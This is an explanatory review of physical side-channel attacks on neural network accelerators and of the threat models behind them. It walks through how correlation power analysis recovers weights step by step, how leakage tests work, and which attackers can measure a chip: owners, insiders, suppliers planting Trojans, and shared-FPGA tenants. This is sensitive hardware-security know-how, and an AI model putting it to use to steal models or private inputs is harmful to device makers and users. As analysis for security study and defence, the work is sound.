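# Realistic threat models for physical side-channel attacks on neural network accelerators

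## How a chip's power use and radiation reveal a neural network

A physical side-channel attack extracts secret information from a computer by measuring a physical property while it runs, usually its power use or electromagnetic radiation. The attacker does not need a flaw in the software. Researchers developed these attacks in the 1990s to extract secret keys from smartcards, and since about 2018 they have used them on neural networks. They have recovered the structure of networks, some of the trained values (for small networks, close approximations of all of them) and, in some cases, users' input images.

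Many of the newer targets are accelerators, hardware that speeds up neural network arithmetic. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) includes in this category graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which a designer can reconfigure after manufacture, and fixed-function chips such as tensor processing units. Companies now build such hardware into smart cameras, drones and cars, where the person holding the device may want to copy the model. The maker can lock the memory so that nobody can read the model out directly, but the chip still has to compute with the model, and the power it uses depends on the values it processes.

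The danger this poses to a particular product depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can measure. Each assumption corresponds to a step of the attack, so this section describes the steps first.

### Layers, weights and partial sums

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns a list of input numbers into another list, which becomes the next layer's input. In an image classifier, the first inputs are pixel values and the last outputs are scores for classes such as "dog". In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind, each neuron multiplies each input by a separate number, called a weight, and adds up the products and one more number, called the bias. It then applies a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Convolutional layers do much the same with a small grid of weights that slides across the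 image. Training sets the weights and biases, which are together called the parameters. The designer chooses the architecture, which consists of the types, sizes and connections of the layers.

Multiplying two lists item by item and summing the products gives a dot product, and nearly all the work of a network consists of dot products. Hardware builds each one up in steps. A multiply-accumulate unit multiplies one weight by one input and adds the result to a running total in a register, a small store inside the chip. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, write the step as

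z(i+1) = w(i)·x(i) + z(i), with z(0) = 0,

where w(i) is a weight, x(i) the input that goes with it and z the running total, or partial sum. An attacker who knows the inputs and has already worked out the earlier weights faces only one unknown in each new partial sum. That is why most attempts to recover weights target this quantity.

An accelerator is fast because it runs many of these units in parallel. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which all units receive the same input in the same clock cycle and each multiplies it by the weight of a different neuron. Another common layout is the systolic array, a grid in which each unit passes its partial sum directly to a neighbour instead of through memory. In the 3-by-3 example in *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against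 AI Accelerators* (Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues, 2023), one entry of the result passes through three units in three clock cycles, and each unit adds one product. In both layouts, many partial sums change at the same time, and a measurement of the whole chip's power combines the power used by all these changes.

### Why the data shows up in the signal

A chip's transistors switch when charge moves onto or off their gates, and the resulting flow of electrons consumes power and produces radiation (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011, *Introduction to differential power analysis*). Which transistors switch depends partly on the data. For example, more may switch when a processor adds the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 than when it adds 01 and 00.

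A trace is one recording of the power or electromagnetic signal during one run. An operation that lasts a millisecond, sampled five million times a second, gives a trace of 5,000 points. Any single bit contributes little to the trace. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces from a smartcard running the AES cipher and examined the moment when the card computed one intermediate byte. The readings averaged 116.9 on the recorder's scale when the lowest bit of that byte was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a standard deviation of about 10 in both cases. (The 1 drew less power because of how this circuit happened to be built.) The two groups overlap so much that an attacker can learn almost nothing about the bit from a single trace. But if the traces split about evenly between the groups, the five-unit gap between the averages is about fifteen times its uncertainty, which is too large to be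 chance.

The power use of large chips also depends on the data they process. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), Bhalachandra and colleagues found that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, drew 67% more power on average when multiplying matrices of random values than when multiplying fixed-valued matrices of the same size. Gregersen and colleagues later changed power use by nearly 40% by varying the distribution, placement and bit similarity of the values and the share of zeros. A likely cause is bit flips, as hypothesized in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022). Each of the GPU's 3,456 double-precision units takes in 192 bits, all of which may flip from one cycle to the next. These averages over enormous multiplications establish that a GPU's power use depends on its data, but they fall far short of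 showing that an attacker could identify a single weight.

Brosch and colleagues divide a chip's power into data-dependent, operation-dependent and constant parts, plus noise. On an accelerator, most of the data-dependent part hinders the attacker, because the data in every unit other than the target also affects the power. They simulated an array with no measurement noise and calculated the ratio of the variation due to one unit to the variation due to the rest. This ratio fell towards zero once more than 16 units ran in parallel.

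### Correlation power analysis

The standard way to pull a weight out of such a signal is correlation power analysis (CPA), which Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, set out for ciphers in 2004. It needs a leakage model, a formula that predicts the signal from the data. Two are in common use. The Hamming weight of a number is the count of one-bits in its binary form. The Hamming distance between two numbers is the count of bits that change when one replaces the other. Brier and colleagues assume that the power W follows

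W = a·H(D ⊕ R) + b,

where R is the old value, D the new one, and H(D ⊕ R) the number of bits in which they differ. The constant a sets the scale and b gathers up everything else, noise included. If R is zero, the Hamming distance reduces to the Hamming weight of D.

So the choice between the two models depends on what the wire or register held beforehand. Brosch and colleagues use the Hamming weight for the first product in the array they study, because the register starts from zero, and the Hamming distance for every later partial sum, because each one overwrites the one before it. By the formula of Brier and colleagues, an attacker who gets one bit of the earlier value R wrong in an eight-bit word loses a quarter of the correlation, and one who gets four bits wrong loses all of it.

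The attack itself goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a trace for each.
2. For the first weight, the attacker lists every value it could have (256 of them if it is an eight-bit number).
3. For each candidate and each input, the attacker computes the partial sum that would have resulted, and from the leakage model the signal that it would have caused.
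4. The attacker compares these predictions with the measured signal at one instant, across all the traces, using Pearson's correlation coefficient. This is the covariance of the two series divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when they have no linear relation.
5. The candidate with the strongest correlation wins. The attacker fixes it and moves on to the next weight. Once a layer is complete, its computed outputs serve as the known inputs of the next layer.

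Pearson's coefficient ignores scale and offset, so the attacker never has to know a or the constant part of b.

A small example shows how this works and where it fails. Suppose the secret weight is 3, the candidates are 3, 5 and 6, and the attacker has one trace for each of the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. The signal follows the Hamming weight without noise. The table gives each product in decimal and binary, with its count of one-bits in brackets.

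| Input | Candidate 3 | Candidate 5 | Candidate 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 = 11 (2) | 5 = 101 (2) | 6 = 110 (2) |
| 3 | 9 = 1001 (2) | 15 = 1111 (4) | 18 = 10010 (2) |
| 5 | 15 = 1111 (4) | 25 = 11001 (3) | 30 = 11110 (4) |
| 7 | 21 = 10101 (3) | 35 = 100011 (3) | 42 = 101010 (3) |

The measured signal is proportional to 2, 2, 4, 3. Candidates 3 and 6 both predict these counts, so both have a correlation of 1. Candidate 5 predicts 2, 4, 3, 3, which has a correlation of exactly zero, so it can be ruled out. More traces with other positive inputs would not distinguish 3 from 6, because doubling a binary number appends a zero and leaves the number of ones unchanged. Nešković and colleagues had this problem in their simulated attack, where the weights 23, 46 and 92 gave similar correlations.

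The attacker therefore tests both candidates on the second partial sum. Let the second weight be 5, also from the list 3, 5 and 6, and let the second inputs in the four runs be 1, 2, 1 and 3. The true sums are 8, 19, 20 and 36, with 1, 3, 2 and 2 one-bits. Weights of 3 and 5 give exactly these counts. With 6 as the first weight, the highest correlation for any second weight is 0.71, so the first weight must be 3. *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (2021) reports the same effect on a dot-product accelerator, where wrong guesses for the first weight scored well on their own but only the correct combination of weights scored well on the later sums.

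The tie would have remained if the list of candidates had included 10, because the pair 6 and 10 doubles every sum and so fits as well as 3 and 5. The attacker would then need another reason to rule that pair out, for instance that a weight later in the row would no longer fit in eight bits if doubled.

(If the register leaks the Hamming distance, the counts differ but the procedure does not. In the fourth run the register goes from 21 to 36, and three bits change, although 36 has only two one-bits.)

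With real measurements, the correct candidate scores below 1, by an amount that varies widely, and the attacker collects traces until its score is clearly higher than the others. In *Guess My Weight* (2026), an attack on neural network software that multiplies floating-point numbers, the correlation between the power use and the Hamming weight of the product had an absolute value between 0.74 and 0.93 at the best points of the trace. In one of the microcontroller experiments described below, the correlation was about 0.1.

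### One trace, many traces, or a second device

CPA needs many traces, but a single trace can reveal some information. Multiplications and activation functions leave different patterns, and a convolution lasts longer than a small pooling step, so an attacker can often identify the sequence of operations by eye or with a classifier. This is called simple power analysis, or simple electromagnetic analysis if the signal comes from an antenna, and attackers use it mostly to recover the architecture. To recover weights, whose effect on any one trace is too small to distinguish from noise, they use differential power analysis, the general name for statistical analysis of many traces, which includes CPA.

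An attacker may also prepare on a second copy of the hardware, called the profiling device. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) describes an attacker who has full control of this copy and full knowledge of the network on it, and who records the signal for known values. These recordings become templates, which the attacker matches against traces from the real target. *Guess My Weight* builds its templates by sorting the profiling traces by the Hamming weight of the 32-bit product and averaging each class. The averages fell almost linearly as the Hamming weight rose, so the attacker could extrapolate to classes missing from the data.

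In a profiled attack, the attacker measures a leakage model on a copy of the target chip instead of assuming one. Profiled attacks tend to need fewer traces from the target, but they also assume that the attacker can get a copy and that it behaves like the target.

### What a leakage test shows

Many papers report a leakage test before, or instead of, an attack. The usual one is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which the company Cryptography Research proposed in 2011 for checking cryptographic devices. Whitnall and Oswald describe its main form in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*. The tester records one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs. At each point in time, the tester divides the difference between the two sets' averages by the statistical uncertainty of that difference to get a value t. If the absolute value of t exceeds 4.5, the tester concludes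 that the signal depends on the data at that point. The smartcard bit above, with a ratio of about fifteen, would easily exceed this threshold.

At a single point, a threshold of 4.5 gives a false alarm about once in 100,000 tests. But a trace has many points, and with 5,000 independent ones the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%. With a million, it is close to certain. The original procedure therefore runs the test on two separate sets of traces and counts a leak only if both show it at the same point and in the same direction.

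The greater risk is overinterpreting a correct detection. Schneider (2015) points out in *Leakage Assessment Methodology* that leakage detected by a single fixed-versus-random test is not always exploitable. On a neural network, the two sets of traces differ in their inputs, so the test may detect only the chip loading those inputs, which doesn't involve the weights. Given enough traces, it will also detect differences too small to be useful. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, treats TVLA as a qualitative tool whose result has limited quantitative meaning on its own. Failing to detect leakage is also weak evidence that there is none, since a larger sample or a different test might have found some. In a threat model, a published t-value supports the claim that a signal exists, but the claim that an attacker can recover weights from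 it needs a separate demonstration.

### From smartcards to neural networks

These methods, and the habits of thought that go with them, come from attacks on ciphers. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, introduced both simple and differential power analysis in 1999, with smartcards as the main example, and reported that they had extracted keys from almost 50 different products. A cipher combines a known message with a secret key, a byte at a time, so the attacker can test 256 guesses for each byte separately. In a neural network the input takes the place of the message and the weight takes the place of the key. (Qaiss and colleagues doubt that the analogy holds for whole networks.)

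In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) applied this substitution to complete but small networks on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit Atmel ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3. They assumed a passive attacker who does not know the architecture, can feed the network random inputs, sees its outputs and faces no countermeasures. With an electromagnetic probe close to the chip, they counted the neurons of small networks from a single trace. To find where a layer ended, they tried to recover a neuron's weights twice, once assuming the neuron received the current layer's inputs and once assuming it belonged to the next layer, and kept the assumption that gave the higher correlation. They identified the activation function from its running time. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU took about 6 microseconds and the sigmoid function about 189 on average.

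The attack recovered the weights using correlation power analysis (CPA) on the product of input and weight, mostly at reduced precision. A network for handwritten digits with four hidden layers of 200 neurons had an accuracy of 98.16%, and the recovered copy reached 98.15%. For a small convolutional network, accuracy fell from 78.47% in the original to 78.11% in the copy.

Later work usually starts from *CSI NN*, but its success can mislead readers about the danger to accelerators. The microcontrollers it attacked perform one multiplication at a time, so each weight's multiplication appears separately in the trace. Batina and colleagues expected the method to work on GPUs and FPGAs with a suitable leakage model and more measurements, but they did not test it on either.

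### The parts of a threat model

According to *SoK*, a review of the field by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), nearly all published attacks assume that the attacker is physically close to an unprotected device, can collect and analyse traces, and has an identical device for profiling. Other assumptions depend on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants the parameters may also need to know the dimensions and values of the inputs, the architecture and the hardware design.

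A finer division, into six parts, follows the steps of the attack more closely. The right-hand column shows how *CSI NN* fills them in.

| Part | What it settles | Batina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which secret, and how exact the copy must be | Architecture and weights, at limited precision |
| Access | Where the attacker can measure, and for how many runs | Device in hand, chip package opened, as many runs as needed |
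| Knowledge of the hardware | Which leakage model fits, and which stored value to predict | Hamming weight, because the data bus resets to zero before each instruction |
| Knowledge of the model | Whether the attacker can compute any prediction | Architecture unknown, inputs known |
| Measurement | Whether the signal rises above noise and other activity | Near-field probe and oscilloscope, with averaging for a larger network |
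| Timing | Whether the same operation lines up across traces | Start and stop signals, with traces realigned for each neuron |

Strength in one part of the attack rarely makes up for a gap in another. An attacker who has an excellent probe but cannot see the inputs has no predictions to correlate with the traces. If the attacker knows every input but cannot align the traces, they compare the prediction for one multiplication with the signal from another.

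## Stating what the attacker wants and what that requires

The attacker's goal comes first in a threat model because the other parts depend on it. For example, a shop's smart camera might run a neural network to recognise people. A competitor of the camera's maker who wants to copy the network can buy a camera, show it any picture and record traces for weeks. An attacker who wants to know whom the shop's camera saw on a particular day has to record at the shop that day, cannot choose the pictures, and gets only one trace of each. Both attackers exploit the same kind of leak from the same type of chip, but a laboratory demonstration of the first attack is weak evidence that the second is feasible.

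Méndez Real and Salvador describe the two attackers in much the same way. Their model thief has a legal copy of the network, can feed it chosen inputs and sees the outputs. Their data thief neither knows nor controls the inputs and outputs but already knows the network, because it is public or was recovered in an earlier attack.

### Four goals

Horváth and colleagues give two reasons for an attacker to extract a network's architecture. The maker may have used a standard architecture with publicly available weights, in which case identifying the architecture may be enough to get a working substitute. Or the attacker may need the architecture for a later attack on the weights or inputs. Otherwise, the architecture has to be trained before it can do anything. Most of the research is about architecture. Potluri and Koushanfar's review, *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*,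 which isn't limited to physical attacks, classed 81% of attacks and defences as being about the architecture and 19% as being about the parameters. Anyone who judges the danger to weights by the number of papers on "model stealing" will therefore overestimate it.

A second possible goal is to recover every weight bit for bit. Potluri and Koushanfar measure success by the largest error in any parameter, max|θ − θ̂|, where θ is the true value and θ̂ the recovered one, so a single wrong weight means the attack has failed. The difficulty depends heavily on the number format, since a one-bit weight has only two possible values and a 16-bit weight has up to 65,536.

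Most thieves would settle for the third goal, an approximate model that works. Potluri and Koushanfar distinguish two kinds. If f(x) is the original's output for an input x and f̂(x) is the copy's, a "high-accuracy" copy keeps the difference between them small on the original's training data. A "high-fidelity" copy has f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible x. Even a high-fidelity copy does not need the original's weights. Suppose a hidden neuron has weights 1 and 3, no bias, a ReLU function and one outgoing weight of 4. A copy with weights 2 and 6 and an outgoing weight of 2 has weights that are off by as much as 3, but it gives the same output for every input, because doubling the input to ReLU doubles its output and halving the outgoing weight cancels this.

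Many papers report something weaker than either, namely that the copy is right about as often as the original. Batina and colleagues, for example, report accuracies of 98.16% and 98.15% for the two networks. Two classifiers that each get 900 of 1,000 images right can still disagree on 200 of them. Such disagreement hardly matters to a company that wants to sell a rival product, but it matters more to an attacker who wants to use the copy to design images that fool the original.

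An attacker can get an approximate model in two ways. One is to recover the weights roughly, which Qaiss and colleagues found takes orders of magnitude fewer traces than recovering them exactly. The other is to recover only the architecture from the traces and train a substitute. *DeepEM* (Yu et al., 2020) did this for binarized networks, whose weights and layer outputs take only two values, running on an FPGA. Méndez Real and Salvador report that the substitutes lost between 1.1% and 26.2% in accuracy relative to the originals. This second method requires no leakage from the weights, but the attacker needs training data, or enough queries with visible outputs to build some.

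The last goal is to recover the private input or some fact about it. Recovering every pixel of a medical scan is much harder than recovering its outline or class, and the outline may be all the attacker wants.

### The scheme of Horváth and colleagues

Horváth and colleagues (whose review the previous section drew on for its list of common assumptions) separate capabilities that they ascribe to every attacker from knowledge that depends on the goal. They give each a code:

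- G1: The attacker is physically close to the device, which has no countermeasures.
- G2: The attacker can collect and analyse power and electromagnetic traces.
- G3: The attacker has a profiling device identical to the target.
- I1, I2 and I3, for recovering inputs: The attacker knows the dimensions of the input (I1), the architecture (I2) and the parameters (I3).
- A1, for recovering the architecture: The attacker knows the dimensions and values of the inputs.
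- P1, P2 and P3, for recovering parameters: The attacker knows the dimensions and values of the inputs (P1), the architecture (P2) and the hardware design (P3).

They then coded 27 attacks published between 2018 and 2024, some of which have more than one goal. Twelve recover only the architecture or parts of it. Seven of these assume known inputs, and the other five assume nothing beyond the G capabilities. Eleven recover weights, and all assume known inputs. Seven of the eleven also assume a known architecture, while the other four recover it first. Only two, both by Yoshida and colleagues on systolic arrays, were coded as assuming knowledge of the hardware design. Two of the five attacks on inputs assume that the attacker knows the weights.

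The table gives these codes for each of the four goals, with two rows each for the approximate model and the inputs. The scheme has no separate category for an approximate model, so the two rows for that goal extend the scheme.

| Goal | Codes | What the attacker needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A1 or none | Often the inputs |
| Exact weights | P1, P2, sometimes P3 | Inputs and architecture; for some accelerators, the hardware design |
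| Approximate model from rough weights | P1, P2, sometimes P3 | The same |
| Approximate model by training a substitute | A1 or none, for the first step | Then training data, or queries with visible outputs |
| Exact inputs | I1, I2, usually I3 | Architecture and weights, or a period of recording chosen inputs in place of the weights |
| Outline or class of an input | I1, I2 or none | Dimensions or architecture; for the class, labelled traces may do instead |

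The "none" in the last row comes from an experiment by Horváth and colleagues, who identified handwritten digits from electromagnetic traces 88.6% of the time without using the network's architecture or weights. But they trained their classifier on labelled traces of the same network, and the scheme has no code for that requirement.

The scheme has other gaps. G1 combines two assumptions that can fail separately, since a device may be easy to reach but well protected, or the reverse. Some attacks do not need G3, because CPA with an assumed leakage model does not in itself require a second device. P1 covers both an attacker who only sees the inputs and one who chooses them. Horváth and colleagues acknowledge that an attack by Gongye and colleagues on an encrypted FPGA accelerator needs carefully chosen inputs, and therefore a stronger attacker, but the attack has the same P1 as the rest. No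 code covers the outputs. The scheme works well as a first checklist, but a threat model that fills in every code can still be incomplete.

### How one goal depends on another

I2, I3 and P2 are also goals of other attacks, so one attack can depend on the results of another. Recovering weights requires the architecture, because an attacker cannot predict a partial sum without knowing which inputs are multiplied by which weights, and that depends on the types and sizes of the layers. Recovering exact inputs usually also requires the weights, because too many pairs of weight and pixel values give the same product. Errors carry over from one attack to the next. If the attacker mistakes a non-square kernel (the small grid of weights in a convolutional layer) for a square one, the recovered weights will be wrong, and so will any inputs computed from them.

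Researchers who start in the middle of the chain usually cite other people's attacks to justify this. Qaiss and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact architecture, arguing that architectures are often public or easy to infer. This is reasonable for a product built on a well-known network. For a custom network, it holds only if someone can recover the architecture from the same chip, and success on one chip does not guarantee success on another. Horváth and colleagues note that an attacker can count layers by eye in traces from less powerful processors, but often not in traces from FPGAs and GPUs, where too many operations run at once.

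Recovering the weights with CPA requires knowing the inputs, and vice versa. An attacker who starts with neither must first recover the weights during a period when the inputs are known, and then record the victim's use of the device. A threat model for private inputs has to justify both steps. The first is easy to justify for a mass-produced camera, because the attacker can buy another one that probably contains the same network. If a hospital has trained its own network, the attacker can't buy a device with those weights and would need to carry out the first step on the hospital's own machine.

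Some attackers can skip links. If the network is public, an attacker who wants to steal data already has I2 and I3. If an outline is enough, that attacker may not need the weights.

### How other surveys classify attackers

Méndez Real and Salvador sort attackers by how much they know about the network. In their black-box scenario, the attacker does not know the model but can query it with any input and see the output. In the gray-box scenario, the attacker knows part of the model, such as the architecture. In the white-box scenario, the attacker knows all of it, including the training data.

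These labels are common, but their meaning varies from paper to paper. Potluri and Koushanfar reserve "black-box" for an attacker who knows only the inputs and outputs. Taken literally, that definition makes anyone with a power trace a grey-box attacker, including Batina and colleagues, whose attack Méndez Real and Salvador list as black-box. In *TPUXtract*, an attack on Google's Edge TPU, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) also apply the term to the hardware, because they did not know the chip's internal design, compiler or instructions. Yet their black-box attacker can load other models onto the device. Readers can therefore infer very little from the label alone about whether an attack would work on a given product.

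The two surveys also disagree about particular attacks. Wei and colleagues recovered input images from an FPGA in *I Know What You See* (2018). Méndez Real and Salvador classify this attack as white-box, with the architecture and parameters known, whereas Horváth and colleagues assign it only I1 and I2. The second classification looks right, since Méndez Real and Salvador's own description of the attack mentions the network's structure and the image size but not the weights.

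By contrast, a security reviewer who relied only on Horváth and colleagues' taxonomy would underestimate what Dubey and colleagues' attack on a binarized network in *MaskedNet* (2020) requires. Horváth and colleagues assign the attack P1 and P2 but not P3, which implies that the attacker doesn't need to know the hardware design. But according to Méndez Real and Salvador, the attacker simulates, cycle by cycle, how the registers of a ten-stage adder circuit switch, which is impossible without knowing the circuit. They list hardware details as a requirement and add that such details are often not public.

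Mohammadi and colleagues use the same three targets (architecture, parameters and inputs) but sort attackers by behaviour (passive or active) and access (physical or remote). They do not sort attackers by knowledge, though they mention it when describing individual attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) likewise separates software from hardware side channels and puts invasive hardware attacks in a separate group. These divisions help decide which attacks belong in a threat model for a cloud server and which in one for a camera. They do not separate an attacker who knows the architecture and chooses every input from one who knows neither the architecture nor the inputs, because both may be passive and physical.

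### What authors leave unstated

Some assumptions that determine whether a result carries over are missing from all of these classifications, and often from the paper's own threat model.

How many layers an attack can recover may depend on whether the target network was trained. BarraCUDA, an electromagnetic attack on a small Nvidia GPU, targeted a network with random weights, according to Qaiss and colleagues, who cite personal communication with the BarraCUDA team. They then simulated attacks on random and trained versions of the same eight-layer network, with 10,000 noise-free traces each. On the random versions, every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards, while on the trained one the attack got much further. With random weights, the values passing through the network either grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero. The deep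 layers therefore received almost the same input every time, without the variation that correlation power analysis (CPA) needs. In these simulations, using random weights made the deeper layers look safer than they are.

Attacks also differ in how much of the network they cover. Most of the weight-recovery papers that Horváth and colleagues reviewed demonstrate the method on a single 3-by-3 kernel, which has nine weights. Brosch and colleagues mention an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that reached kernels in the first two layers. If the stated goal is to copy a whole network, results like these demonstrate only the first step.

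Threat models also tend to omit the control over the device that an attack requires. The usual example is the trigger, the signal that starts the oscilloscope recording. In their threat model, Kurian and colleagues give the attacker physical access, the ability to load other models and set the target's weights to zero, and random inputs of known dimensions. They mention only later, when describing the measurements, that they configured a pin on the device to mark the start of each run. The buyer of a locked product may be unable to do that. Méndez Real and Salvador report that Maji and colleagues, who attacked microcontrollers, switched off peripherals such as the interrupt controller and serial interface to get cleaner traces. An attacker needs control of the device's software to do this.

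The outputs an attacker needs to see are also easy to overlook. Brosch and colleagues point out that one electromagnetic attack on a binarized network needs the score for every class, not just the winning label. A camera that only unlocks a door reveals neither the scores nor the label.

### What counts as success

The attacker's goal also needs a precise measure of success, because a vague one can make a result about one secret look like a result about another. Kurian and colleagues report 99.91% accuracy for their attack, which they tested on image networks including MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50. That figure is for recovering layer settings, which are each layer's type, number of nodes or filters, kernel size, stride, padding and activation function. They did not try to recover the weights, of which ResNet-50 has about 25 million.

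*Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, a press release from the researchers' university, NC State, describes the result as the ability to "recreate a stolen AI model with 99.91% accuracy". The percentage refers to the model's layer settings, which the release calls "hyperparameters" without explaining the term. The experiment doesn't show that 99.91% of the weights are correct, or that the copy gives the same answer as the original 99.91% of the time. For a threat model, the figure is strong evidence that someone with this much control over an Edge TPU can recover a model's architecture, but it isn't evidence about whether they can recover its weights.

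Specialists can make the same mistake. Horváth and colleagues cite 99.99% as the accuracy of the weights that Dubey and colleagues recovered. Méndez Real and Salvador give 99.99% as the statistical confidence with which the correct guess stood out after 45,000 measurements. These are probably the same number, in which case it measures how confident the attacker can be in a guess, not the share of weights recovered correctly.

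Another problem with measuring success by the share of correct weights is that only a researcher who already has the true weights can calculate it, as Méndez Real and Salvador point out. A real attacker must decide when to stop without knowing this share. The obvious alternative is to run the copy and the device on new inputs and compare their outputs. This requires access to the device's outputs, even if the attack on the weights did not.

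## Who can get close enough to measure the chip

An attacker can measure a chip's power on the board's supply line, through the radiation a few millimetres above the package, with a circuit inside the chip, or by reading a number that the operating system reports. Each method is available to different people, and the signal quality varies widely. *High-Fidelity Model Extraction Attacks via Remote Power Monitors* (Dubey, Karabulut and colleagues, 2022) compares two of these methods on the same board. Recovering three one-bit weights took 400 traces with an oscilloscope on the power line and 25,000 with a sensor circuit inside the chip.

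| Who | For how long | What they can record |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or thief of a device | Weeks or more | Power on the supply line, or radiation close to the opened chip |
| Insider or supplier | As long as nobody notices | The same, with real users' data, or signals from a hidden circuit |
| Someone nearby with an antenna | Minutes to days | Weak radiation, mixed with that of other electronics |
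| Tenant on the same FPGA | As long as both rent it | Supply voltage, millions of times a second |
| Software on the same machine | As long as it runs | Average power, about a thousand times a second |

### Owners, thieves and people nearby

Anyone who buys a device has the best access to it. They can work unsupervised, open the chip package or solder a resistor into the supply line, and buy another device if they ruin the first. A threat model for a mass-market camera or drone can assume that the attacker has this access.

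The buyer may not get as clear a signal as published experiments do, because many researchers measure evaluation boards instead of products. Dubey and colleagues used a SAKURA-X board, which provides an isolated power line as a direct output. A similar board, the SAKURA-G, has a built-in amplifier. Without it, the signal in one well-known attack (described below) was only a few millivolts, about as large as the noise. A camera has neither feature, so its owner has to build the equivalent. An owner has plenty of time to do this but also needs the skill.

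A thief is in nearly as good a position to copy the model, but not to obtain private data, since measuring a stolen camera's power line reveals nothing about the faces the camera saw before the theft.

Someone who can get near a running device but cannot open it can only measure the signals that leak out. Those signals can still reveal a network's architecture. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) recovered network structures with a cheap magnetic sensor next to a GPU's power cable, and a visitor or a cleaner could leave such a sensor behind. Weights are harder to recover, and *BarraCUDA* used a probe held right at the chip. *Kraken* reported receiving GPU emissions at a distance, which is a much weaker result than recovering a model from them.

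### Insiders and suppliers

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, assume an attacker who works for the company that runs the accelerator or belongs to the team that designed it. This person wants users' private inputs, for example medical scans that stay encrypted until they reach the chip, and measures the power with an oscilloscope or a hidden monitoring circuit. The attacker knows the image size and the structure of the first layer but not the weights. (Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, describes the attack as needing no knowledge of the architecture, but Wei and colleagues list it among their assumptions.)

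The accelerator that Wei and colleagues attacked feeds the image through a line buffer, which takes in one pixel per clock cycle and multiplies the patch of pixels around it by the kernel. Where the image is plain background, successive patches are identical, so few bits change and the chip draws little power. A passive attacker marks every low-power cycle as background, which leaves the silhouette of the object. The researchers tested this on 500 images of handwritten digits, using a single trace for each reconstruction. A separate classifier recognised 81.6% of the silhouettes when the network had 3-by-3 kernels and 64.6% when it had 5-by-5 kernels, which thicken the outline.

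An active attacker can also run chosen images on the accelerator before the victim uses it. Wei and colleagues recorded 300 digits this way and stored which patches of pixels went with which power readings under nine kernels. For each of 200 new digits, they looked up the readings to find candidate patches for every cycle. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they chose candidates that agreed on the shared pixels. The classifier recognised 89.8% of the resulting images, compared with 15% when they averaged the candidates.

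The conditions favoured the attack because the network was binarized, the digits had a pure black background, and the convolution unit used more than 80% of the power in the researchers' simulation. They also recovered the outline and some of the shading of a mammogram, but a single image is weak evidence. They state that the attack depends on the line buffer and does not apply directly to GPUs or TPUs.

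The attack also assumes more access than it seems to. An insider who carries an oscilloscope into a server room still has to reach the supply line of a production board, and Wei and colleagues took all their measurements on the SAKURA-G in a laboratory. They showed what an insider could do with a good trace, but whether an insider could get one depends on the company's controls.

A supplier can avoid that problem by adding a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit, during design or manufacture. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, consider a Trojan that counts the values passing between an accelerator's on-chip buffer and its multipliers. An attacker can instead use microprobing, which means opening the chip and tapping its internal wires. Both methods give exact counts, unlike a power trace, but the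 attacker must know how many multipliers the accelerator has, how they are connected and the order in which it assigns work to them.

The counts constrain the architecture quite tightly. Some accelerators read each weight once and keep it in place until they have finished with it. In such a design, the number of weight reads in a convolutional layer is

W = R²·C·K,

where R is the width of the kernel, C the number of input channels and K the number of kernels. Suppose the attacker counts 1,728 reads in the first layer and knows that the input is a colour image with three channels. Then R²·K is 576, which leaves eight possibilities, from 576 kernels of width 1 to a single kernel of width 24. If the output has 32 by 32 values per kernel and the attacker counts 65,536 writes, there must be 64 kernels, and their width is 3.

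Weerasena and Mishra used more checks of this sort to recover the structures of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and YOLOv2. An earlier attack that used only main-memory traffic had narrowed AlexNet to 24 possible structures.

Few attackers seem to fit this model, however. Someone who can tap the wires that carry the weights could usually read the weights, which are worth more than the architecture. Counting makes more sense for a Trojan that is too small to store or send out much data, but someone has to plant it before manufacture and collect the counts from the finished product. A chip supplier or an intelligence agency could plausibly do both. A company that wants to copy a rival's camera would do better with an ordinary electromagnetic probe.

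A supplier can also tamper with the model instead of the chip. Meyers trained networks so that their power use depended more strongly on the class they predicted, which raised the accuracy of inferring the class from power measurements by up to 33%. The supplier still needs a way to measure the device that runs the model.

### How a circuit on a shared FPGA senses its neighbour

All circuits on an FPGA draw current through the same wiring, the power distribution network. When one of them suddenly draws more, the voltage drops for the others too. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *MERCURY*, give the drop as

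V = I·R + L·dI/dt,

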